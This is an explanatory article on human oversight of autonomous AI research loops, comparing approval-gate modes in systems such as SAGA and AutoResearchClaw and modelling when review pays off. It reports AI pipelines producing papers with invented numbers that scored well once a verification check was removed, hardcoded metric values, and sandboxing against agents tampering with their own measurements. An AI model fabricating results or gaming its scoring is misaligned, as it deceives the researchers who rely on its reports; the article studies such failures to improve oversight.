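# Human oversight of autonomous AI research loops: co-pilot, semi-pilot and autopilot modes, and where approval gates help

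## What a research loop is and where a person can step in

An autonomous research loop is a system of AI agents that does research in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the agents propose an experiment or a design, run it, analyse the result and use the analysis to choose what to try next. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that can act as well as write, for instance by searching the web or running code. Researchers have built such loops for fields including machine learning, drug design, materials science and wireless communications. A person supplies the starting goal. The designers can then leave the loop alone until it finishes, or make it stop at set points until somebody has looked at its latest proposal.

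Stopping for human review takes time, and is worthwhile only if the person notices something the system missed. Some of the most damaging errors to miss are in the objective, which states what the loop should maximise, minimise or require. A loop with a bad objective keeps running and returns better and better scores for the wrong thing. The central question about overseeing these loops is whether human review finds such errors, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the cycle the person sees.

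### One turn of the loop

Suppose a team wants a new antibiotic against the bacterium *E. coli*. Software can predict from a molecule's structure how strongly the molecule will stop the bacterium growing, so the team can search for molecules with good predicted scores before paying anyone to make one. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran this search in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* using a system called SAGA, whose four agent roles are convenient names for the stages of a research loop.

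The planner turns the team's goal, a sentence or two of ordinary language, into objectives such as "maximise predicted activity" and "minimise predicted toxicity", each with an optional weight. The implementer writes a scoring function for each objective, which is code that takes a molecule and returns a number. The optimiser starts from a pool of molecules, generates variants of the good ones, scores everything, keeps the best and repeats. The analyser then examines the best molecules and writes a report on how the scores have moved, what looks wrong and what to change. The planner uses that report to set the next round of objectives.

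The loop has two cycles, one inside the other. In the inner cycle, the optimiser searches for molecules that score better on a fixed set of scoring functions. Only the outer cycle, through the analyser and the planner, can change those functions and therefore what counts as a good molecule.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, a system whose loop revises its hypotheses, whereas SAGA's revises its objectives. Arbor starts from an existing piece of work and keeps a tree of hypotheses about how to improve it. A coordinating agent picks a promising hypothesis and hands it to a short-lived agent, which tests it in an isolated copy of the code. The coordinator records the outcome on the tree, including failures, and continues until the budget runs out, no promising hypothesis remains or the result satisfies the objective.

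### Three modes, by what the person sees

An approval gate is a point where the loop stops until a person accepts, edits or rejects what it proposes. Du and colleagues gave SAGA three modes, which differ in where a person can intervene.

| Mode in SAGA | What the person sees | What the person can change | When the loop waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-pilot | The analyser's report and the planner's proposed objectives | Both, by accepting or rewriting them | In every iteration, at the analysis and again at the new objectives |
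| Semi-pilot | The analyser's report and the optimisation results | The feedback that goes to the planner, and whether to continue, stop or change course | In every iteration, at the analysis |
| Autopilot | The final output | The initial goal and background information | Never |

Co-pilot and semi-pilot modes differ in whether a person can change the objectives directly. Suppose a chemist looks at the best molecules so far and thinks that nobody could make them. In co-pilot mode, the chemist can add "maximise ease of synthesis" to the list of objectives. In semi-pilot mode, the chemist can only comment, and the planner decides whether to add an objective, change a weight or leave everything as it is for that round.

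Even in co-pilot mode, the scientist approves objectives as words, and the implementer then turns them into code with no approval gate in between. A scientist who approves "maximise drug-likeness" has not approved the function that computes drug-likeness, and may never see it.

Gates also differ in timing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models in agent systems, describes three common patterns. A person can approve a consequential action before the agent takes it, or review an action afterwards, before the system builds on it. In the third pattern, escalation, the agent runs freely until a risk signal such as low confidence triggers a halt. In SAGA's co-pilot mode, a person approves the objectives before the search and reviews the analysis after it. Semi-pilot mode keeps only the review.

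What reviewers receive matters as much as when they receive it. *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which the responsible agent produces diagnostics for other software and a readable report for people at each gate. Researchers can also inspect the underlying models, code and results, but they don't have to. A team can instead assign the decision to validation agents alone. The gate is then an automatic check, a test that software runs and that can stop the loop with no person present.

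### What can be wrong with an objective

"The loop optimised the wrong thing" can describe several different faults, and a reviewer who would quickly spot one may be unable to detect another.

- Missing objective. The loop optimises something the team does want and ignores something else it also needs. When Du and colleagues rewarded an optimiser only for product purity in the design of a chemical separation process, it reached high purity with some equipment that had no effect on the separation, because nothing penalised the extra units.
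- Wrong weight. All the objectives are there, in the wrong proportions. Take two invented molecules: A scores 0.9 for activity and 0.2 for drug-likeness, while B scores 0.6 for both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.60. With equal weights, B wins by 0.60 to 0.55.
- Poor proxy. The code computes the score correctly, but the score tracks the wanted property badly. A molecule can have a high predicted activity and do nothing to real bacteria.
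- Faulty scoring code. The objective is right in words and wrong in the program. The crudest case is a function that returns 0.95 for every candidate because an agent typed the number in.
- Uninformative measurement. The experiment cannot answer the question, whatever result it gives. An ablation removes one component of a method to find out what the component contributes. If the versions with and without the component run identical code, the comparison will show no effect, and the component has nothing to do with it.

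The boundaries are not sharp. The optimiser's purity score could equally be a poor proxy for a good plant or a case of missing objectives. The labels are useful mainly because they point to different remedies: adding an objective, changing a number, finding a better predictor, correcting the code or redesigning the experiment.

SAGA's results contain milder examples. In the antibiotic search, the optimiser working alone on the initial objectives raised predicted activity, but its molecules had much lower drug-likeness than the full system's. In the separation task, the designs were sensitive to the weights, and material flow scores varied more in semi-pilot and autopilot modes than in co-pilot mode.

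The evidence on proxies comes from a laboratory test. Du and colleagues had SAGA design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumours exploit to evade the immune system. They tested 24, and three attached. No single computed metric separated those three from the rest with statistical significance, but a composite score that SAGA had assembled did (p = 0.03). With only three successes, a useful metric could still miss significance, and one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence for the composite. Still, a team that relied on one standard metric would have had little reason to trust its ranking.

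Software can catch some of this. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a research idea into a written paper. Before running an experiment, it scans the code for hardcoded metric values, a form of faulty scoring code, and for identical ablations, a form of uninformative measurement. Such a scan cannot detect that a team forgot to ask for drug-likeness.

Ordinary coding errors usually show up as a crash, an empty file or a degenerate result, and the loop can often repair them. Liu and colleagues, for example, built in a routine that records how an experiment failed and generates a targeted fix. Faulty scoring code is also a bug, but the run finishes and the numbers look plausible. The loop then uses those numbers to rank its candidates, which carries the mistake into every later step.

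Even with a good objective, an agent might cause harm outside the experiment by deleting files it should not touch, sending data out or downloading a ready-made answer. The standard defence is a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that, as Zhou and colleagues put it, limits what the agent can read, write and modify. Liu and colleagues cut off network access while experiments run, and they route all metrics through a read-only program so that the agents' code cannot redefine its own measurements. The read-only program protects the objective against one kind of tampering, but containment otherwise does little to fix a bad objective. A fully contained loop can still spend a week maximising a useless score.

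### The same names for different arrangements

Designers of these systems use the same mode names for different things, so anyone comparing them has to check what each name means. "Co-pilot" varies the most. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a system that carries a person's research idea through literature review, experiments and report, co-pilot mode has a checkpoint at the end of each subtask, where the reviewer either lets the work proceed or has it repeated with notes on what to improve. In AutoResearchClaw, Liu and colleagues use "CoPilot" for six chosen decision points in a much longer pipeline, and call approval at every stage "Step-by-Step". In SAGA, co-pilot means that the person reviews the analysis and the objectives in every iteration.

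Arbor's *Interaction Modes (Human-in-the-Loop)*, a page of the system's documentation, lists four modes and does not use the pilot terms. In auto mode the system never pauses. In direction mode it stops at key points for the person to choose where to explore, and in review mode it stops for the person to approve or edit each idea before a run. Collaborative mode has both kinds of gate. Approving an idea in review mode does not mean approving the measure that will decide whether the idea worked. Arbor also accepts typed instructions at any time in any mode, so a person can redirect a run without a gate or a pause.

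Guo and colleagues define three other modes. Researchers lead the work in "agent-assisted" mode, approve designated handovers in "gate-supervised" mode, and see only the beginning and the end in "end-to-end" mode. A team can pick a different mode for each stage, which makes it hard to give a whole project one label. *Claw AI Lab* (2026) uses "mode" for kinds of research work (Explore, Discussion and Reproduce) rather than levels of oversight.

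*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more general vocabulary, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It reserves the "copilot" metaphor for the lowest level, where the user plans and the agent helps on request. On this scale, a scientist in SAGA's co-pilot mode looks more like a collaborator, who can edit the agent's plan directly. The semi-pilot scientist is close to a consultant, who can comment and ask for changes but cannot freely edit the output. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its designers require it to consult the user before each action.

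Such scales are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) credits them with a ten-level scale of automation and traces a line from it through the levels of driving automation to the current levels for AI agents.

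### When a gate pays for itself

A gate makes sense if the errors it removes cost more than the gate does. A simple model puts the net value of one gate, for one proposal, at

p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × H

Here p is the chance that the proposal contains an error, d is the chance that review finds and fixes the error, and L is the loss that the fix prevents. The term c covers the reviewer's time and the waiting. In the last term, f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound proposal, and H is the resulting harm.

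In an invented example, one proposal in ten contains an error (p = 0.1) that would waste 40 hours (L = 40). Review takes half an hour (c = 0.5), and the reviewer spoils one sound proposal in twenty (f = 0.05), which wastes four hours each time (H = 4). If review catches 60 per cent of errors, the gate saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 hours per proposal. Subtracting 0.5 hours for the review and 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 for spoiled proposals leaves a net gain of 1.72 hours. If review catches only 10 per cent of errors, the gate saves 0.4 hours and the net result is a loss of 0.28. The gate breaks even when review catches 17 per cent of errors (d = 0.17).

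With these numbers, the case for the gate depends on d. Even for the same reviewer, d varies with the kind of error and what the reviewer can see. A chemist looking at a dozen structures may notice within a minute that the objectives omit drug-likeness, but has almost no way to discover from the analyser's report alone that a scoring function returns a constant.

Waiting for a reviewer can also make a gate lose more time than it saves. Suppose the proposal arrives in the evening, the loop stands idle for eight hours, and the team values an idle hour at a quarter of a working hour. Then c rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the gate with the good reviewer loses 0.28 hours, the same as the gate with the poor one. Arbor has a setting that lets the run continue if a gate receives no answer within a time limit. This caps the waiting, but a proposal that goes through unanswered has had no review, so its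 d is zero.

In this model, adding more gates does not always save time. After one review that catches 60 per cent of errors, only 4 per cent of proposals still contain one. A second review of the same proposals that also catches 60 per cent would gain about 0.27 hours, compared with 1.72 for the first. It would probably catch a smaller share, because the remaining errors are ones a person has already missed. If it catches 30 per cent of them, it loses 0.21 hours.

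The reasoning so far treats L as fixed, which makes late gates look more useful than they are. An error in the objective in the first iteration shapes every later search, so each cycle that passes before somebody notices adds wasted work that no later review can recover. Catching the error early is worth more, even though the reviewer has less evidence then, because there are no odd-looking molecules to react to before the optimiser has run.

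Automatic checks can save time even when they find few errors. On the same invented numbers, a scan that finds only one error in ten, takes a hundredth of an hour and never blocks sound work saves a net 0.39 hours per proposal, while review by a person with the same detection rate loses 0.28 hours.

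## AutoResearchClaw: seven schedules of intervention compared

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw, their idea-to-paper system, on the same ten topics under seven schedules of intervention, from none to approval at every stage. The schedule with six targeted interventions produced the best papers. Requiring approval at every stage did about as well as requiring it at three.

Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions at those gates. Expert guidance was prepared before the run and inserted when the run reached a scheduled stage, with no scientist reviewing the work live. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at a given stage, but not whether a person at that stage would notice a problem. In the gate-value model, the script fixes the chance of detection in advance, and no time is spent waiting for a reviewer.

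### The pipeline and the schedules

AutoResearchClaw has 23 stages, which fall into eight phases.

| Phase | Stages |
| --- | --- |
| Scoping | 1 set the goal; 2 break down the problem |
| Literature | 3 plan the search; 4 collect papers; 5 screen them; 6 extract findings |
| Synthesis | 7 identify gaps; 8 generate hypotheses |
| Design | 9 design the experiment; 10 write the code; 11 plan resources |
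| Execution | 12 run the experiment; 13 repair and refine it |
| Analysis | 14 analyse the results; 15 decide what to do next |
| Writing | 16 outline; 17 draft; 18 review; 19 revise |
| Finalisation | 20 quality gate; 21 archive lessons; 22 export; 23 verify citations |

An earlier version had 12 stages and used a single language model call to search the literature, screen it and extract the findings. The poor results affected every later stage. Versions with more than 30 stages required too much work to rebuild context at each step. In the current version, every stage has a required output format and acceptance criteria. For instance, a stage may require at least two hypotheses to be marked as falsifiable. Software can check that the mark is there, but this doesn't show that the hypothesis is good.

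At stages 8 and 14, three agents with assigned roles criticise the work and a synthesiser combines their views. For machine-learning hypotheses, an "innovator" proposes risky ideas, a "pragmatist" considers whether the team has the resources to test them, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses. At stage 15, the system either proceeds to writing, refines the experiment, or abandons the approach and returns to new hypotheses. It can refine the experiment up to ten times and change direction up to twice. The first 15 stages are therefore the research loop, and the last eight turn its results into a paper.

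Under the Gate-Only schedule, a human intervenes at literature screening, experiment design and the final quality gate. CoPilot adds interventions at the hypotheses, the analysis of results and the paper draft. Pre-Experiment keeps only the three early interventions from CoPilot, and Post-Experiment keeps only the three late ones. Thorough has interventions at eight phase boundaries. Step-by-Step covers all 23 stages, though most of its interventions are approvals without further input.

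None of the targeted schedules includes an intervention at stage 10, where an agent writes the experiment code. Faulty scoring code can therefore be used without anyone having read it, as in SAGA's co-pilot mode.

CoPilot also has SmartPause, a form of escalation that pauses for the researcher at any stage where the system's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrides it and less where the researcher approves almost automatically.

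This might save a lot of reviewing, but it looks poorly suited to catching errors in the objective, because a loop can assign high confidence to a score that measures the wrong thing. The adaptation could make matters worse, since a researcher who approves without reading trains the system to stop pausing for review. Liu and colleagues tested SmartPause only as part of CoPilot, so its own contribution is unknown.

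Work on uncertainty in agents gives further reason for caution. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which evaluates 14 ways to estimate an agent's uncertainty, points out that predicting failure accurately does not by itself make an intervention effective. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using such estimates to support decisions, not as safety guarantees, partly because training can reduce the uncertainty signal without removing its cause.

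### Results on ten topics

The ten topics came from ARC-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of open research questions. Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance, with no conference or journal involved. The second-to-last column shows acceptance recalculated over all ten topics.

| Schedule | Stages covered | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics | Interventions (per table) |
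| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20, plus SmartPause | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 | 8 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 | 23 |
| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 | 3 |

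The published percentages leave out invalid runs. CoPilot's 87.5 per cent is seven papers out of eight, but two more topics produced no valid paper. Someone starting ten projects would want to count those two as well. CoPilot's figure then drops to 70 per cent, which is still the highest. Post-Experiment falls the most, from 50 to 30 per cent.

Ten topics is a small sample, however. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the accepted papers were distributed among the runs at random. For seven acceptances against two, the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. Excluding the invalid runs makes it seven of eight against two of eight, with a p-value of about 0.04, so whether the difference meets the conventional 0.05 threshold depends on whether invalid runs are counted. For CoPilot against Gate-Only or Step-by-Step, seven acceptances against five, the p-value is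 about 0.65.

Fisher's test is also slightly off here, because it treats the runs as unrelated even though the schedules share their topics. An exact paired test, which compares the schedules topic by topic, would give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.18 for CoPilot against Full-Auto, depending on how many topics led to acceptances under both.

The average scores are somewhat more persuasive. On topics where both schedules being compared produced a paper, CoPilot scored 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto and 2.16 higher than Step-by-Step. These gaps are close to the differences between the overall means, so CoPilot's lead is not just a result of failing to produce papers on the hard topics.

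Liu and colleagues report 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their table, but 19 and 29 in their text. SmartPause could account for CoPilot's extra 13. Step-by-Step might have 29 interventions across 23 stages because a run that loops back passes through some stages twice. The discrepancy matters for budgeting a reviewer's time, because CoPilot needs about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the table's figures, but about two thirds as many by the text's.

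The paper's text also describes Gate-Only as the only schedule with ten valid papers, but Step-by-Step also has ten in the table. The table is probably right here, because it implies 13 invalid runs in total, which matches the separate failure analysis.

### What the quality score measures

Liu and colleagues describe only topic T10 in detail, and they label its scores as coming from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality gate. If the other scores come from there too, four of the schedules intervene at the stage that scores the papers. Those four (Gate-Only, CoPilot, Step-by-Step and Post-Experiment) all have mean scores above 5. Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment, which have no intervention at that stage, have means of 4.03 and 4.28. Late guidance that improved the papers would produce the same pattern, so this is only a reason for doubt.

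In a second comparison, two AI reviewers from outside the pipeline graded the experiments on 25 topics, using a rubric for each topic that covered the code, its execution and the analysis of results. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto scored 0.596, so CoPilot's score was about 9 per cent higher. In the ten-topic study, CoPilot's mean quality was 80 per cent higher than Full-Auto's. The scales are different, and advice about the paper draft has little chance to help in an evaluation of the experiment stage. Still, most people who read only the ten-topic results would expect CoPilot to have a much larger effect on the research itself.

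Nearly four fifths of that smaller gain came from the analysis of results, which counts for half of the total score. The execution score rose only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.578. The scripted advice seems to have helped the system draw conclusions from its experiments more than it helped the system run them.

Other teams have since run AutoResearchClaw without human input, with much worse results. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system built on AutoResearchClaw, and compares the two on 12 ARC-Bench topics. AutoResearchClaw produced usable measurements on only 5. A blind AI reviewer gave its code, results and papers an average of 24.8 out of 100, with zero for each topic that had no paper. AI Scientist v2, an older system that Liu and colleagues had found clearly worse than AutoResearchClaw, scored 48.2.

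Ma and colleagues also had an AI reviewer apply the standards of a major machine-learning conference. It gave every paper in that round, from both SAGE and AutoResearchClaw, between 2 and 3 out of 10. AutoResearchClaw's papers averaged 5.00 on a more lenient scale designed for autonomous research, so a pass mark of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

*AutoResearch* (2026), which presents a separate system made by the company EvoMap, reports an audit with a similar result. The auditors confirmed 15 problems in AutoResearchClaw's work and 5 in EvoMap's on an image-retrieval task, and 7 and 4 on a matrix-multiplication task. Both teams were comparing a rival's system with their own, and Ma and colleagues attributed two of AutoResearchClaw's missing papers to infrastructure faults. The two teams' figures are therefore better evidence that AutoResearchClaw is unreliable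 when left alone than of how unreliable it is.

### What early and late advice fixed

Early guidance mainly made experiments feasible. On topic T02, the system had planned to test 240 combinations of conditions. The scripted advice cut this to 60, which fitted the budget, and specified suitable statistical tests. The smaller design guards against an uninformative measurement, which is likely when only a small fraction of the combinations finish.

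Yet Pre-Experiment improved the average paper by only 0.25 points over Full-Auto. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to later stages, where the system could still draw unsupported conclusions from a well-designed experiment. Late guidance addressed this by making the claims match the measurements and having the paper state how far those claims applied. Post-Experiment produced some of the strongest individual papers in the study.

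It also produced the fewest valid ones, six out of ten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to late advice being unable to create missing experimental evidence. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why Full-Auto, which had no advice, produced eight. The two schedules are identical until stage 14, so unless the late guidance itself stopped some papers, the difference of two is due to chance. This gives some idea of how much chance affects the rest of the table.

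Of the 13 invalid runs, 11 ended at stage 17, where an automatic check prevents the system from drafting a paper if no usable metric exists. Some runs failed because they had planned too much for the budget or used an impossible cross-validation setting, and others because they lacked a software package or could not load a dataset. A scientist's advice at the design stage might prevent an overambitious plan, but someone would still need to install a missing package.

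### Why approving everything scored lower

Step-by-Step covers every stage that CoPilot covers, and Liu and colleagues gave the same guidance at a given stage in every schedule that covered it. Step-by-Step should therefore have received all of CoPilot's scheduled advice, but it scored about two points lower.

Step-by-Step also combined early advice on feasibility with late advice on claims, which weakens the explanation that CoPilot did best because of that combination. Pre-Experiment scored 0.25 points higher than Full-Auto, and Post-Experiment scored 1.05 points higher. Step-by-Step scored 1.16 points higher, roughly what one would expect from adding those two gains. CoPilot was the outlier, scoring 3.24 points higher.

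Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise but no information. The extra text in a language model's context could distract from the text that matters, or an approval could close a stage that needed more work. They did not test either mechanism. One way to do so would be to add different numbers of empty approvals to CoPilot's six interventions.

SmartPause could also explain the gap, since only CoPilot has it. If the count of 19 interventions is right and the additional 13 contained real advice, CoPilot received more guidance than Step-by-Step, and the comparison is not really about frequency. With one run per topic, part of the gap may be chance.

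Fatigue cannot explain the result, because the reviewer was a script. Studies of coding agents suggest that live reviewers who face constant requests may start approving without looking. This makes the result hard to apply to real teams. A tired reviewer might do worse than the Step-by-Step script, but an attentive one might do much better, because the script approved most stages whatever they contained.

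Liu and colleagues' audit of 20 finished papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step shows that those approvals involved little checking. All 20 papers had the abstract before the title, and in 17 the export had turned a figure caption into a section heading. Anyone who opened the files would have seen these faults within seconds, yet the Step-by-Step papers had been approved at the export stage.

### Topic T10: eight identical zeros

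T10 is about cross-validation, a standard way to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. A researcher trains the model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. Leave-one-out cross-validation, for example, holds back a single data point each time. With small datasets the estimate can be very inaccurate, and the goal of T10 is to find the most reliable method for choosing a model.

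The published benchmark data, *ARC Bench* (2026), appear to include the same topic, labelled ML10. Liu and colleagues' paper lists accuracy as the metric for T10, but the main metric for ML10 is estimation bias, the gap between estimated and actual performance. The aim is to minimise this bias, so a program that mistakenly subtracted each estimate from itself would give every method a bias of zero, which is a perfect score.

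In the Full-Auto run, the debating agents accepted their hypotheses without checking whether the planned methods would give distinguishable results within the available budget. The system tested eight methods, and all of them had zero bias and zero variance.

An automatic check flagged the identical pairs of conditions and gave a separate warning about the zero variance, but it could not stop the run. The system went on to analyse the results and write a complete paper that did not establish which method was better.

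The paper then went through the number check, which Liu and colleagues built to prevent fabrication. During the experiments, software records every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not alter. After drafting, a verifier extracts each number from the paper and looks for it in the registry under the right experimental condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the paper is rejected. In other sections, a visible placeholder replaces any unmatched number.

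The zeros passed the check because they were real measurements, recorded in the registry with the rest of the run's 51 metrics. The check establishes where a number came from, but the fault in T10 was in the experiment that produced it. In terms of objective errors, this was an uninformative measurement, perhaps caused by faulty scoring code.

The paper failed Stage 20 with a score of 4.0, but by then the system had used the whole budget for the topic. The score was also almost exactly the Full-Auto average, so a researcher could not have told from it that this paper had an unusual kind of fault.

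The CoPilot run did much better, scoring 8.0. Its scripted guidance was to confirm that the methods gave nonzero contrasts, that leave-one-out cross-validation fitted the time budget, and that the paper reported no metrics absent from the logs. The system then tested nine approaches and found measurable differences between them. Some warnings about the comparisons remained, and the paper listed them as limitations.

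The guidance was scripted and asked for nonzero contrasts, which is close to naming the fault, so this is not a clear case of a human catching what the machine missed. A scientist without that script would have had to anticipate the problem or spot it in the results. In the CoPilot run, the contrarian agent also questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences, so the credit doesn't belong to the script alone.

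The problem would probably not have been hard to spot in the results, since most researchers would stop to ask why eight methods all showed zeros. The software had even written a warning, but Full-Auto had no rule to send it to someone or halt the run.

### Checks that can stop a run

Later systems have such rules. SAGE diagnoses a failed experiment by generating several explanations, having a separate AI critic score them, and applying a fixed rule to choose the repair. On a statistics topic, Ma and colleagues found that SAGE's first repaired experiments did not vary the conditions properly and then returned bit-for-bit identical results. The rule sent the experiment back for changes to the method, and no person intervened. But the experiment grew to an excessive 216 conditions, and the final paper still carried quality flags.

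A fault in a measurement can also show up as instability. In EvoMap's matrix-multiplication task, the program had to finish within 200 milliseconds, stay numerically accurate and give consistent timings over ten trials. According to *AutoResearch*, the first version met the speed and accuracy requirements but failed the consistency requirement. That failure led the agents to discover that the code had confused processor time with elapsed time. The mandatory consistency test exposed this error in the scoring code, which a test of the score alone would have missed.

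But stopping on every suspicious pattern can also interrupt sound experiments. On one quantum-computing topic, SAGE found that two methods, IQP and ZZ, were equivalent as implemented, and a mathematical check confirmed this to machine precision. Their identical results were a valid finding, but a rule that always treated identical results as a bug would have sent the experiment back for repair. Each halt therefore needs a follow-up step to determine whether the pattern is a bug. This could be a review by a person with the relevant expertise or, as in this case, a mathematical check.

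### Removing the number check

The number check does not help with T10, but it does prevent papers from reporting values that have no measurement record. Liu and colleagues removed parts of AutoResearchClaw one at a time and ran each version three times per topic without human input, keeping the best result. Of 10 papers, 3 reached the pass mark with the number check and 5 without it, but a manual audit found that 3 of those 5 contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

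That leaves 2 accepted papers without invented numbers, compared with 3 when the check was in place, so the apparent improvement came entirely from papers with invented numbers. The quality score rewarded those papers, which would have given a team tuning the system for a higher acceptance rate a reason to switch the check off. The scores alone would not have revealed the problem, and people found it by comparing the papers with the logs.

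Removing the agents' debates lowered mean quality from 5.62 to 4.25. Without automatic repair, the system completed papers on only 6 of the 10 topics, even with three attempts at each. These mechanisms operate in both Full-Auto and CoPilot, and they set the baseline that any human advice has to improve on.

### Three attempts without advice

The full system's best-of-three average of 5.62 is well above Full-Auto's 4.03 in the comparison of schedules, and above every other schedule except CoPilot. The language models cost roughly $3 to $15 per run, so three unattended attempts could look like a cheap substitute for a reviewer.

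The protocols are too different to support that conclusion. The lower figure comes from one run per topic and covers eight valid papers, while the higher one takes the best of three runs and covers all ten topics. Liu and colleagues did not give CoPilot or Gate-Only three attempts. Only 3 of the 10 best-of-three papers reached the pass mark, compared with 5 from a single Gate-Only run per topic. Since the other seven scored below 5, the three successes must have averaged more than 7, which is about CoPilot's level. Unattended runs could produce papers that scored as well as CoPilot's, but they did not do so often.

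The gap between the two figures also gives a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. If scores for repeated runs on a topic follow a normal distribution, the best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 1.59 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. With eight shared topics, chance alone would often produce a one-point difference between two schedules, such as Gate-Only's lead over Full-Auto, but would seldom produce CoPilot's lead of 3.21. Although this estimate ignores the difference in completed topics, it suggests that CoPilot's higher scores are more than luck. The number of accepted papers is too small to settle the question.

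Keeping the best of several runs also makes the choice of score more important, because each additional run could produce a better paper or one whose faults the score misses. The same selection procedure picked three papers with invented values and passed them as acceptable when the number check was removed.

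## Agent Laboratory and PaperClaw: feedback between stages

AutoResearchClaw's guidance came from a script, so its results cannot show what a live reviewer would notice or fix. In two other systems, people responded to the work itself. Agent Laboratory (January 2025) stopped after every stage for a researcher's review, and the papers it wrote with this feedback scored somewhat higher than those it wrote alone. In *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe PaperClaw, a June 2026 system that lets a person revise a draft and reruns only the stages the revision affects. They concluded that guidance mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail. Both comparisons are small, and PaperClaw's provides almost no statistical evidence.

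### How a stage was repeated

Agent Laboratory has seven subtasks: reviewing the literature, planning, preparing data, running experiments, interpreting the results, writing a report and refining it. At each co-pilot checkpoint, the reviewer sees what the agents have just produced, such as a literature summary or a draft report. If the reviewer wants a subtask repeated, the system adds the reviewer's note to the agents' prompt. The note might ask for a missing paper or experimental technique.

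A note is only a request, which the agents can follow badly. In this respect, Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode is closer to SAGA's semi-pilot mode, where a person can only comment, than to SAGA's co-pilot mode.

The checkpoints also do not cover the scores that guide work within a stage. During experiments, one module writes and edits programs, and a language model grades each one from 0 to 1 on how well its code and output match the plan. Another module revises the report to raise its score from a simulated conference reviewer. In co-pilot mode, the human sees the resulting programs and report but never approves the scoring.

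### Scores with and without checkpoints

To test autonomous mode, the developers gave the system five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. They ran each question with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), producing 15 papers. Ten volunteer PhD students each rated three papers using the review criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All three models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, so the scores don't show how well current systems write papers.

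In co-pilot mode, each researcher guided two papers, one on a topic of their own and one on a question chosen from the same five. The system used o1-mini for everything except the literature review. *Agent Laboratory* does not give the number of co-pilots, but the averages for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, which would fit four people and eight papers. Outside researchers then rated the results.

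| Papers | Model | Human rating (of 10) | Automated rating (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | GPT-4o | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Autonomous | o1-mini | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Autonomous | o1-preview | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Co-pilot, set questions | Mainly o1-mini | 4.5 | Not reported |
| Co-pilot, own topics | Mainly o1-mini | 4.25 | Not reported |

The co-pilot papers averaged 4.38, which is 0.58 above the autonomous average but well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024. The fairest comparison is probably between o1-mini's papers on the set questions, which scored 4.5 with a co-pilot and 3.8 without. If there were four co-pilots, though, the 4.5 is based on four papers, and the researchers picked which questions to work on. The abstract of the January preprint says human involvement "significantly" improves quality, but the version of *Agent Laboratory* published in November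 2025 dropped that word.

The largest reported gains were in technical quality (0.75 on a four-point scale) and soundness (0.48). Those figures compare co-pilot papers written mainly with o1-mini against an average over all three models. Compared with o1-mini's autonomous papers, the quality gain falls to 0.45 and the soundness gain rises to between 0.6 and 0.7.

In the developers' figures, significance and contribution barely changed, and quality and soundness rose more than clarity and presentation. This counts against their explanation that co-pilots had worked more on presentation than on experimental results. A simpler explanation is that co-pilots helped the system answer the same question more competently, which did not make the answer much more important.

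The co-pilots gave their own papers 2.13 out of 4 for technical quality, while outside researchers gave the same papers 2.75. The developers attribute the co-pilots' low ratings to the difficulty of getting agents to carry out their exact vision. Having watched the work, the co-pilots may also have known about faults that weren't visible in the finished papers. Either way, a reviewer can see a problem and still fail to get it fixed. In the gate-value model, a perceptive note that the agents ignore adds nothing to d.

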